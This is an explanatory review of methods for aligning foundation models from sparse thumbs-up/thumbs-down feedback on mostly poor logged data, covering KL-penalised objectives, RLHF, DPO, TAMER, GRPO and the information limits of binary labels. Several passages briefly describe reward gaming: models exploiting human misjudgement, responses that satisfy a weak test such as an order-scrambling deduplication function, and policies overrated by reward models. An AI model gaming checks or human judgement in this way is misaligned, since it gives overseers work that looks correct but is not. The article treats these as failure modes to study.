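# Learning from Binary Human Feedback on Suboptimal Data: Methods for Aligning Foundation Models

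## What is being learned, from which labels and which data

Learning from binary human feedback means training an AI system on one-bit judgements of its behaviour, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply or a mark for whether a robot completed its task. Developers use it to fit foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) to what people want from them. These judgements are easy to collect because people give them while using the product. They are hard to learn from because most of the recorded behaviour has not been judged, much of it is mediocre or bad, and a single bit does not show how much better a judged reply might have been.

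### A log with few thumbs in it

Suppose a software company logs the conversations developers have with its coding assistant. One developer asks it to remove the duplicates from a list while keeping the order. The assistant returns a function that removes the duplicates but scrambles the order, and the developer clicks thumbs-down. In the next entry, a colleague asks about an error message, gets a long and roughly correct explanation, and moves on without clicking anything. Thousands of entries are like the second one.

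Ratings in real logs are about this sparse. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined how 372 developers used Cider Chat, an assistant in Google's internal programming environment, over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which Nam et al. attribute to users having little reason to interrupt their work. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports higher rates for a chatbot deployed in 2022, whose users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. Crowdworkers who judged the messages independently called the liked ones good more often than other messages, and the disliked ones much less often, so the clicks carry information about quality.

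User ratings do not measure the quality of the whole log. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three in four of the ratings that users of Anthropic's Claude gave in October and November 2024 were thumbs-up. It also warns that people who give ratings are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from ordinary traffic, so this figure does not show that three in four of all replies were good.

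A policy, π(y|x), is the assistant treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x. For the duplicates request in the coding log, it might put a total probability of 0.2 on functions that work and 0.8 on functions that fail. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the assistant as it was at the start of training. The trained model should not drift too far from it.

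The behaviour policy is whatever system or person produced the recorded responses, and it may differ from the reference model. A log that runs for months may mix responses from several versions of the assistant, and the company may not have stored the probabilities each version assigned to its words. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, describe such a log as a set of triplets, each with a prompt, a response and a reward, from an unknown behaviour policy. Offline learning is training on this fixed record without generating new responses.

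Suboptimal data are recorded behaviour that is worse than the best available. The scrambled list is a failure. The long explanation is a mediocre success, but it is also suboptimal if the same assistant could have produced a short and exact one. A binary label, which judges a single response as good or bad, cannot distinguish a mediocre success from an excellent one because both get the same thumbs-up.

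The reward, r(x,y), is the number that training is meant to raise. The simplest coding sets it to 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. An entry without a click has no reward, which is different from a reward of 0.

A value function, V(x), estimates how well things will go from a given prompt, before the assistant has chosen a response. If the current assistant solves the duplicates request one time in five, its value there is 0.2. The advantage of a response is the difference between what it earned and what the value function led one to expect:

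A(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x)

A working function has an advantage of 0.8 on this prompt, and a failing one has −0.2. On an easy prompt with a value of 0.9, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The clicks are the same in both cases, but the advantage is larger in magnitude when the outcome is unexpected, as with a success on the hard prompt or a failure on the easy one. In tasks with many steps, the value function adds up the rewards still to come, and each action has its own advantage.

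### Human values and value functions

The word "value" has two easily confused meanings in this field. In "value learning", it refers to human values. Value learning tries to use people's feedback or behaviour to infer what they want, so that developers can train a model towards it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a suitable reward for this in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. The paper connects this difficulty to wider concerns about misalignment between "our values and the objectives of our RL systems" (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards). Feedback helps because people can often recognise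 the behaviour they want even when they cannot specify or demonstrate it.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) explains that in reinforcement learning, the reward function defines the agent's goals through immediate rewards, while the value function estimates the future reward to expect from each state under the current policy. A value function has no ethical content of its own, and even a chess program can have one.

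The forecast V(x) still helps infer what people value. Whether a user clicks thumbs-up depends on the response and on how hard the request was. A learner that ignores difficulty will attribute approval on easy prompts to the assistant's habits, including bad ones, even though almost any answer would have been approved. Subtracting V(x) removes the part of the reward that the prompt alone explains, so the remainder is better evidence of what people want the assistant to do differently.

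This help is limited because a value function fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels predicts only those labels. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be satisfied with a plausible reply that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one that they do not understand. A perfect prediction of satisfaction would reproduce both errors. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard such feedback as an important early step towards aligning systems with human values, but they also report a dispute over how much it can achieve. One objection is that the system may learn to exploit mistakes in human judgement.

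### The objective and its solution

Most of the methods in this field start from one objective. For each prompt, choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses that π produces. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β > 0 controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

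Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, with binary rewards, the problem has no single solution without the penalty. An assistant that always returns one memorised working function earns the same perfect score as one that keeps the full variety of working functions. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, go further and argue that plain reward maximisation unavoidably collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution.

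*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) compares dialogue models trained offline on recorded conversations, with and without a KL penalty towards a pretrained model. Those with the penalty received significantly better human ratings. They kept to plausible language and became more polite and cheerful, which raised the reward derived from users' reactions. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), based its rewards on cues such as laughter and sentiment, and its method improved on earlier offline methods in ratings from 80 users.

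The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

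To see why this is the solution, solve the formula for r(x,y) and put the result back into the objective. After cancellation the objective equals

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The score is therefore highest at π = π*, where it equals β·log Z(x). This quantity is a value function, the best score that any policy can reach on the prompt once the penalty is subtracted. Richemond and colleagues write it as V*(x) and note that the same expression had already appeared as a value function in "soft" reinforcement learning, which builds such penalties into its definitions.

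With binary rewards the arithmetic is short. Let p be the share of good responses under the reference model for a given prompt. Then

Z(x) = (1 − p) + p·exp(1/β)

For β = 0.5, three prompts of different difficulty come out as follows.

| Good responses under the reference model | Z(x) | Good responses under the best policy | β·log Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.32 | 28% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 2.28 | 65% | 0.41 |
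| 90% | 6.75 | 99% | 0.95 |

The duplicates request is the middle row. The best policy succeeds there 65% of the time, and subtracting a penalty of about 0.24 for moving away from the reference model leaves a value of 0.41. This is higher than the reference model's success rate of 0.2 because it is the value of an improved policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this value, β·log Z(x), exceeds the reference model's average reward by exactly β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the best policy.

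When β is very large, the best policy stays close to the reference model and β·log Z(x) approaches p. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its good responses, with their relative frequencies unchanged. He also argues that real training tends to miss this limit, because a neural network usually cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, and a small β then pushes it towards a few good responses instead of the whole range.

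Z(x) depends on the prompt, and a log offers no direct way to compute it. The sum runs over every response the model could give, whereas the log usually holds one response per prompt, with or without a click. Zhang notes that an estimate needs the reward of all responses or at least of several to the same prompt. How much this matters becomes clear when the solution is written as

β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β·log Z(x)

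The left side is the implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The right side is an advantage, the response's reward minus the value of its prompt, so at the optimum a response should become more likely exactly when its reward exceeds that value. Methods that learn from pairwise comparisons, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), can subtract this equation for one response from the same equation for another response to the same prompt, which cancels Z(x). A single labelled response has no counterpart to subtract, so a method for binary labels has to estimate β·log Z(x), replace it with something simpler, or work around it.

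### Good and bad before comparisons

Binary feedback is older than chatbots. Around 2000, Charles Isbell and colleagues let users of LambdaMOO, an online social world, reward and punish a software agent named Cobot. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count Cobot among the first systems to include people in the reinforcement-learning loop. Other researchers used clicker training, a method borrowed from animal trainers, to teach tricks to robotic and simulated dogs with only positive signals.

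These systems mostly treated human signals as ordinary rewards. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a different approach called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and signals "good" or "bad" by button or voice. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so each signal is a direct label on what the agent has just done. The agent therefore uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the trainer's signal for each situation and action, and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards. The agent does not update the model when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied.

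*Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the framework to deep neural networks and to situations with many more dimensions. In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues argued for keeping the signal binary because an ordinary person can say whether an action was good or bad, while a fine-grained score requires an observer who understands the task and can rate behaviour objectively. Their simulated humans reacted late, missed many actions and left before training had finished. Feedback could harm learning when the algorithm treated a late reaction as an immediate one.

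Another problem is that a person's feedback on an action can depend on how the learner behaved earlier. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route without crossing certain cells. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it performed badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group, and in the third round every participant saw the same passable performance. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants who had seen bad performance gave the first step of the third round an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen passable performance and −10.8 from those who had seen good performance.

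The trainers were thus judging the step against what they had come to expect, so their feedback behaved like an advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm COACH on this interpretation. TAMER instead treats the signal as a sample of the optimal action-value function, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. That function is a fixed measure of how good each action is in each situation. If chatbot users resemble the dog trainers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected over several versions of an assistant do not share one standard, and a reply that pleased people early in the log might have disappointed them later.

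Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two clips was better, rather than asking them to judge single attempts. The clips showed simulated robots or Atari games and lasted one to two seconds. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, so people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially in the robot tasks.

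The researchers also tested whether comparisons helped even when the scores were perfect, by fitting one reward model to comparisons and another to each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. Neither approach was consistently better in the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards so that the model in effect predicted only their sign. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are more like the Atari rewards, which suggests that the argument against absolute scores is weaker for labels with only two levels, since they have no scale to vary. However, the threshold between good and bad can still move, and in the virtual-dog experiment it changed with what the trainer had seen before.

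## The main families of methods for learning human preferences

People can also show what they want by writing the answer themselves or by choosing between two answers, and most of the field developed around these kinds of feedback rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The methods differ in the label they use, what they compute from it, and how good the recorded behaviour has to be. *On the Essence and Prospect* (2024), a survey of alignment methods, broadly distinguishes value learning, which works through a reward function, from imitation learning, which trains the model to reproduce the desired behaviour directly.

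### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour, such as a function that an expert programmer wrote for the duplicates request. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give such examples a higher probability by minimising the average of −log π(y|x) over them. The examples aren't labelled by quality, so the method trains the model to copy all of them. If the company fine-tuned its assistant on every function the assistant had written for the duplicates request, four in five of which fail, the model that best fitted the data would also fail four times in five.

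Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover what the demonstrator was after, in the form of a reward function, and then trains a model to pursue it. The trained model could outperform a clumsy demonstrator if the learner can separate the demonstrator's aims from the demonstrator's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption about mistakes, known as Boltzmann rationality. A person picks option c with a probability

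P(c) ∝ exp(b·E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the option and b measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At b = 0 the choices are random, and as b grows they approach perfection.

With two options, the probability depends only on b multiplied by the difference in utility. If a programmer chooses readable code over fast code 73% of the time, this product is about 1. The programmer could be careful and mildly prefer readable code, be careless and strongly prefer it, or prefer fast code and systematically act against that preference (a negative b). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd readings like the last one.

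People's mistakes also follow patterns. For example, the way a choice is framed affects what people choose, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. A learner that allows only for random error will treat a systematic mistake as a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. This allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought.

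### A reward model and reinforcement learning

The method that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard way to train language models on human preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the standard pipeline into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations to produce the reference model. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which response they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to raise the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

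The Bradley–Terry model connects people's choices to rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with b absorbed into the scale of the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the reward model learns by minimising the average of

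−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A comparison of two failing functions can therefore teach the reward model which one is less bad, but not that both fail. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often better only relative to the alternatives shown, and that models can still learn from well-labelled comparisons in which every answer is wrong. Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined. This doesn't affect the best policy in the reinforcement-learning stage, because dividing by Z(x) cancels the constant, but it means the reward model has no built-in boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

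The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a single scale of quality explains all the choices. But one person may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, and no set of rewards is consistent with all three choices. Preferences may also differ between annotators. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences in such a group, and that annotators would have to rank at least three responses.

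The last stage of the pipeline helps most with poor data. PPO trains on responses sampled from the current model, so a good response can appear and receive a high score even if the original log contains none. But the score comes from the reward model, which may be wrong about responses unlike the ones people compared. Raheja and Pochhi summarise experiments in which the reward model's score kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the true quality peaked and then fell. They estimate that PPO training takes four to eight times the resources of supervised fine-tuning.

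### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which ties each reward to a ratio of probabilities. For two responses to the same prompt, the algebra takes three lines:

r(x,y_w) = β·log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β·log Z(x)

r(x,y_l) = β·log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + β·log Z(x)

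r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β·log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and the subtraction removes it. The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except this difference. Inserting it there, with the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown best policy, gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

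E is the average over the recorded comparisons. A developer can compute every probability in the formula from the two models, so DPO can train on a fixed dataset, much as supervised fine-tuning does.

With one response per prompt, there is no second equation to subtract, so β·log Z(x) does not cancel. On the duplicates request, this term is 0.41 when β = 0.5. A working function has a reward of 1, so its implicit reward should end up at 0.59, while a failing one's should end up at −0.41. On the easy prompt, where 90% of responses are good, the implicit rewards should be 0.05 and −0.95. The gap between success and failure is 1 on both prompts, and a comparison only has to convey that gap. A single thumbs-up should greatly raise the response's probability on the hard prompt and barely change it on the easy one, but the click does not identify which kind of prompt it came from.

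DPO has a corresponding weakness, because it learns only from the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes its training signal as local to each pair, with no calibration across examples. Training can lower the loss even as the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls more. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody judged. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO tends to push rejected responses down faster than it pushes preferred ones up, which can damage the model's performance on responses that resemble the rejected ones.

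The original form of DPO also never samples from the model it trains. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that such offline methods are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the responses of every candidate policy. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples needs coverage of only the best policy's responses. If both recorded answers to the duplicates request fail, DPO shifts probability towards the less bad one and gets no direct evidence about a working function. Some developers therefore repeatedly generate new responses with the current model, collect comparisons of them and run DPO again.

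Several variants change other parts of the loss. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, because DPO tends to overfit when the data always favour the same response. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length, which counteracts annotators' preference for longer answers.

### Labels on single responses

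The term "binary preference" can be misleading here. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey organised by type of feedback, uses it to mean a choice between two responses. The survey groups good-or-bad labels for single responses with numerical ratings, in a separate category.

Ratings can be turned into comparisons if a prompt has several rated responses. Lambert gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset whose users pair the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The coding log rarely has several rated responses to the same prompt, so methods for single labels have to deal with β·log Z(x) in other ways. One option is to train a classifier to predict thumbs-up and use it as a reward model, and another is to fine-tune only on approved responses. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) compare each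 response with a shared reference point, while Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) learns a separate value for each prompt.

These methods can learn from a log in which most behaviour is poor, but they need some approved responses and assume that approval means roughly the same thing throughout the log. The people who trained the virtual dog did not meet this assumption, because they judged the same step more favourably after seeing worse behaviour. Lambert lists single-response labels among the alternatives that researchers have studied in less detail, even though asking whether a response was good or bad is one of the most common ways to collect feedback on deployed models.

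### AI judges and written principles

Developers can also replace the human judge with a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own responses, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model guided by the same principles also chooses the better response in each pair, and developers train a reward model on these choices instead of human comparisons. The mathematics stays the same, but people now contribute mainly by writing the principles.

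The principles do not settle every case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that they inevitably conflict, and that a choice between two responses does not show how the judge weighed the principles. Suppose one principle is to answer completely and another is to be brief. If a judge prefers the long explanation in the coding log, that preference does not show when a shorter one would have been better.

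Some labels need no judge because a program can check the result. In mathematics, a correct answer can be the preferred response and an incorrect one the rejected response. Lambert describes a similar method for teaching models to follow instructions. A developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asks again without that condition. The developer adds both poems to the dataset as answers to the full request and marks the first as preferred.

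The person, model or program that supplies the label has to recognise a good response. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports that AI judges may favour their own outputs, and that their judgements depend on the wording of the prompt and the version of the model. Programs can also mislabel responses. For example, a test that checked only for remaining duplicates would pass the function that scrambles the order, and training against that test would produce more functions like it.

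### Steering while the model generates text

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use the learned reward when the model answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the user sees the one that a reward model scores highest. If 20% of the functions a model writes work and the scores are perfect, choosing from eight attempts gives the user a working function 83% of the time. If only 5% work, this falls to 34%. With imperfect scores, increasing n also makes it more likely that the selected response is one the reward model overrates.

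A value function can steer the model before it finishes a response. The exact solution from the KL-penalised objective also applies one word at a time:

π*(next word | text so far) = π_ref(next word | text so far) · Z(text so far + next word) / Z(text so far)

The text so far includes the prompt, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. As before, β·log Z is a value, but now of an unfinished response.

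Suppose the assistant begins the duplicates function in one of two ways. In 80% of cases it puts the items into a set, which loses their order, and only 5% of these functions work. In the other 20% it uses a dictionary, which keeps the order, and 80% of these work. With β = 0.5, Z is 1.32 after the set, 6.11 after the dictionary and 2.28 before either choice. Steering raises the probability of the dictionary from 20% to 54%. If steering applies the same rule to the rest of the function, the success rate reaches 65%, the same as the best policy's, without changing the assistant's weights.

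Calculating these numbers requires an accurate value model trained on completed attempts. If a different behaviour policy produced those attempts, the model may learn how well that policy finishes a function that starts with a dictionary, and the current assistant could do better or worse.

### What developers use and what surveys agree on

Laboratories disclose little about the preference data behind their current models. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. It is also unknown how much the latest models rely on human comparisons and how much on AI comparisons. The largest recent public sets of human comparisons for training models come from Nvidia's Nemotron team. In one, HelpSteer3-Preference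 (2025), several annotators judged each pair and gave a choice, a score and written comments.

Many teams do without new human data, partly because of its cost. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and says teams often discard part of the early batches. Teams new to RLHF often use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead. Teams that buy comparisons need to keep buying new ones, because comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, an earlier open model, in 14 stages.

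Recent surveys agree on the basic theory. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls PPO the canonical algorithm for RLHF, and Raheja and Pochhi derive DPO from the same KL-penalised objective. They also report that DPO can over-optimise as RLHF with a reward model does, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data.

Researchers still disagree about whether PPO or DPO is better. Raheja and Pochhi cite one comparison in which carefully tuned PPO did better, and another in which better preference data improved results by 8% while switching from DPO to PPO added 2.5%. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that little work has explored which label to choose for a given task and budget. It also cites evidence that training on automatically checked answers may strengthen reasoning the model could already do,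 rather than create new abilities.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Researchers also dispute whether preferences are the right thing to learn. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and that 79% neither defined nor described values. The sample may exaggerate this pattern, because it came from papers that cited four influential works on learning from human feedback and related methods. The annotators also found it hard to agree on what counts as a definition. Their raw agreement was 75%, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22.

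Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed and ideal preferences, interests, and values. These can differ even in the coding log. A developer may instruct the assistant to remove duplicates, intend the order to stay the same, and click thumbs-up on a function without testing it. The click reveals a preference the developer would withdraw after running the code.

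Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on preferences. People form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, but a preference records only which option ranks higher. A learner given only the ranking may be unable to extend it to a new situation. Some values are also hard to put on a common scale. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, but giving each option a single reward number always ranks one higher or makes them equal.

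Other critics raise different problems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences fails to distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that shape what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that even people who agree that AI should be truthful define truthfulness in conflicting ways. *Position* (2026) argues that coherent and sincere preferences can be harmful, and proposes a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives that take priority over them.

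Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends the practice by comparing it to "non-ideal" theories of justice, which try to reduce present injustices without first describing a perfectly just society. Developers can likewise collect judgements of better and worse, reduce known harms and revise the model without a complete theory of value. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that features critics treat as defects, such as continual updating and the lack of fixed principles, are strengths when people disagree about values.

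This is a good answer to the demand that developers define human values before they train anything. It is less convincing when people approve plausible but incorrect code, because further rounds of approval will not expose the error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade off their values, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework. The duplicates request is also a narrow context, and their objection applies mainly to general assistants that act across many parts of a person's life.

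The meaning of a label also depends on why developers should listen to the person who gave it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who provide evidence about facts or community opinion, and those with authority to decide how the system should behave. Ordinary users fit the first role badly because nobody has told them what the designers want. Their clicks could be evidence of whether a reply helped. Giving them authority is harder to justify, because Coyne ties authority to a random or representative sample of the population, and users choose for themselves whether to rate replies.

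### How the families cope with poor data

| Family | Label | Main assumption | What goes wrong on suboptimal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | Example responses | The examples are worth copying | The model copies failures and mediocre successes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Observed behaviour | The learner knows what kinds of mistakes people make | Systematic mistakes look like preferences |
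| Reward model with reinforcement learning | Comparisons | One scale of quality explains people's choices, and the reward model extends it to new responses | Training finds responses that the reward model overrates |
| DPO | Comparisons | The recorded pairs cover the responses that matter | The model learns to favour the less bad of two failures |
| Single-response methods | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval has a stable meaning across prompts and users | Approved examples are scarce, and success on easy prompts looks like skill |
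| AI judges and automatic checks | Model verdicts or test results | The judge or check recognises a good response | Training rewards polished errors and responses that only satisfy the check |
| Steering during generation | Scores for whole or partial responses | The model sometimes produces good responses, and the scores identify them | The samples may include nothing good, or the value model may reflect another policy's failures |

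## Why binary labels say little when most behaviour is poor

Single-response methods all use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. When most of the recorded behaviour is poor, six problems limit what a model can learn from these labels, and collecting more of the same data fixes only some of them.

### A pass mark hides the order of the failures

Suppose the coding assistant makes 100 attempts at a hard request and 95 of them fail. A function with a single wrong comparison sign gets the same thumbs-down as one that deletes the list it should have cleaned. The 100 attempts form 4,950 pairs, and the labels rank only the 475 pairs that contain one success and one failure (5 × 95). The other 90% are ties. If half of the attempts had succeeded, the labels would have ranked 2,500 pairs.

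Ranking failures matters most when a model rarely succeeds, because the model could improve by moving from very bad answers towards near misses. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, measured how much of this ranking a pass mark removes. They trained a model to answer questions about heart problems, with a judge model checking each answer against a list of criteria. They then applied eight reward formulas to the same 6,000 training answers. The pass/fail formula rewarded 21 of them. It gave zero to answers that scored 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88 out of 1 on the checklist, the same as it gave the worst answers. The two partial-credit formulas that the researchers designed rewarded 62% of the answers.

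The judge marked each criterion yes or no, so the information loss came from reducing the whole checklist to one bit. Several binary labels on different aspects of each answer would have preserved much of the ranking of answers.

Collecting more labels does not help if the threshold is strict, because the near miss and the disaster would both get a thumbs-down every time. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies how to recover a table of underlying scores, such as how much each user likes each film, from positive and negative ratings. It shows that this is impossible if a rating is positive exactly when the score is above the threshold, even with a rating for every entry, because very different tables produce the same ratings. Random variation in the ratings, such as from inconsistent judges, can make recovery possible. For example, if the probability of a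 thumbs-up is σ(quality), a near miss with a quality of −0.5 gets one 38% of the time and a disaster with a quality of −3 gets one 5% of the time, so their approval rates reflect the difference in quality.

Davenport and colleagues also reduced real film ratings from a five-point scale to a single bit. Their method still did significantly better than a standard method that used the full ratings. The two methods made different statistical assumptions, so the result does not show that the discarded detail was worthless. Their theory also assumes that a few shared factors explain most users' tastes. In a coding log, where a response usually has one label at most, a learner would similarly have to pool labels from responses it treats as similar.

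### Rare successes carry few bits

The information in a label depends on how uncertain the outcome was. If a share p of attempts succeeds, a label carries at most

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. This is the label's entropy. *bits per sample*, an essay on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, uses it to explain why pass/fail rewards teach a weak model so slowly. At a success rate of 5%, each success carries 4.3 bits because it is surprising, but 19 labels in 20 are failures that carry 0.07 bits each. The average is 0.29 bits.

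| Success rate | Most information per label | Labels needed for one bit | Variance of the label | Groups of eight attempts with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 3.5 | 0.048 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 88 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

The variance is p(1 − p). *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects it to how much a model can learn from a prompt, and notes that it is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. The figures for groups of eight matter for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is zero and so is every advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the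 reward curve then flattens because the remaining prompts are either solved every time or failed every time, and that developers can mistake this for convergence although the model could still improve on the hard prompts.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, show that four measures of the signal in binary rewards all peak when half of the attempts succeed. They tried to bring training closer to that rate by starting new attempts from the opening steps of earlier ones, using successes on tasks that the model mostly failed and failures on tasks that it mostly passed. In software engineering, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best level in half the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model reached roughly that level 1.55 times as fast. Part of the speedup came from replaying recorded steps instead of generating them. The technique needs at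 least one success to start from, so it cannot help with a task on which all eight attempts fail.

More data helps when successes are rare, but the number of successes matters more than the size of the log. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) studies a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes when one outcome is rare, and shows that the variance of the method's estimates is inversely proportional to the number of rare outcomes. A log of a million attempts with a 0.1% success rate contains 1,000 successes, and halving the typical error would take about 4,000 successes, or four million attempts. An analyst can delete most of the failures with almost no loss of precision, provided that the remaining failures still far outnumber the successes and the analyst corrects for the deletion. Copying the successes to balance the data takes more computing time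 and can make the estimates less precise.

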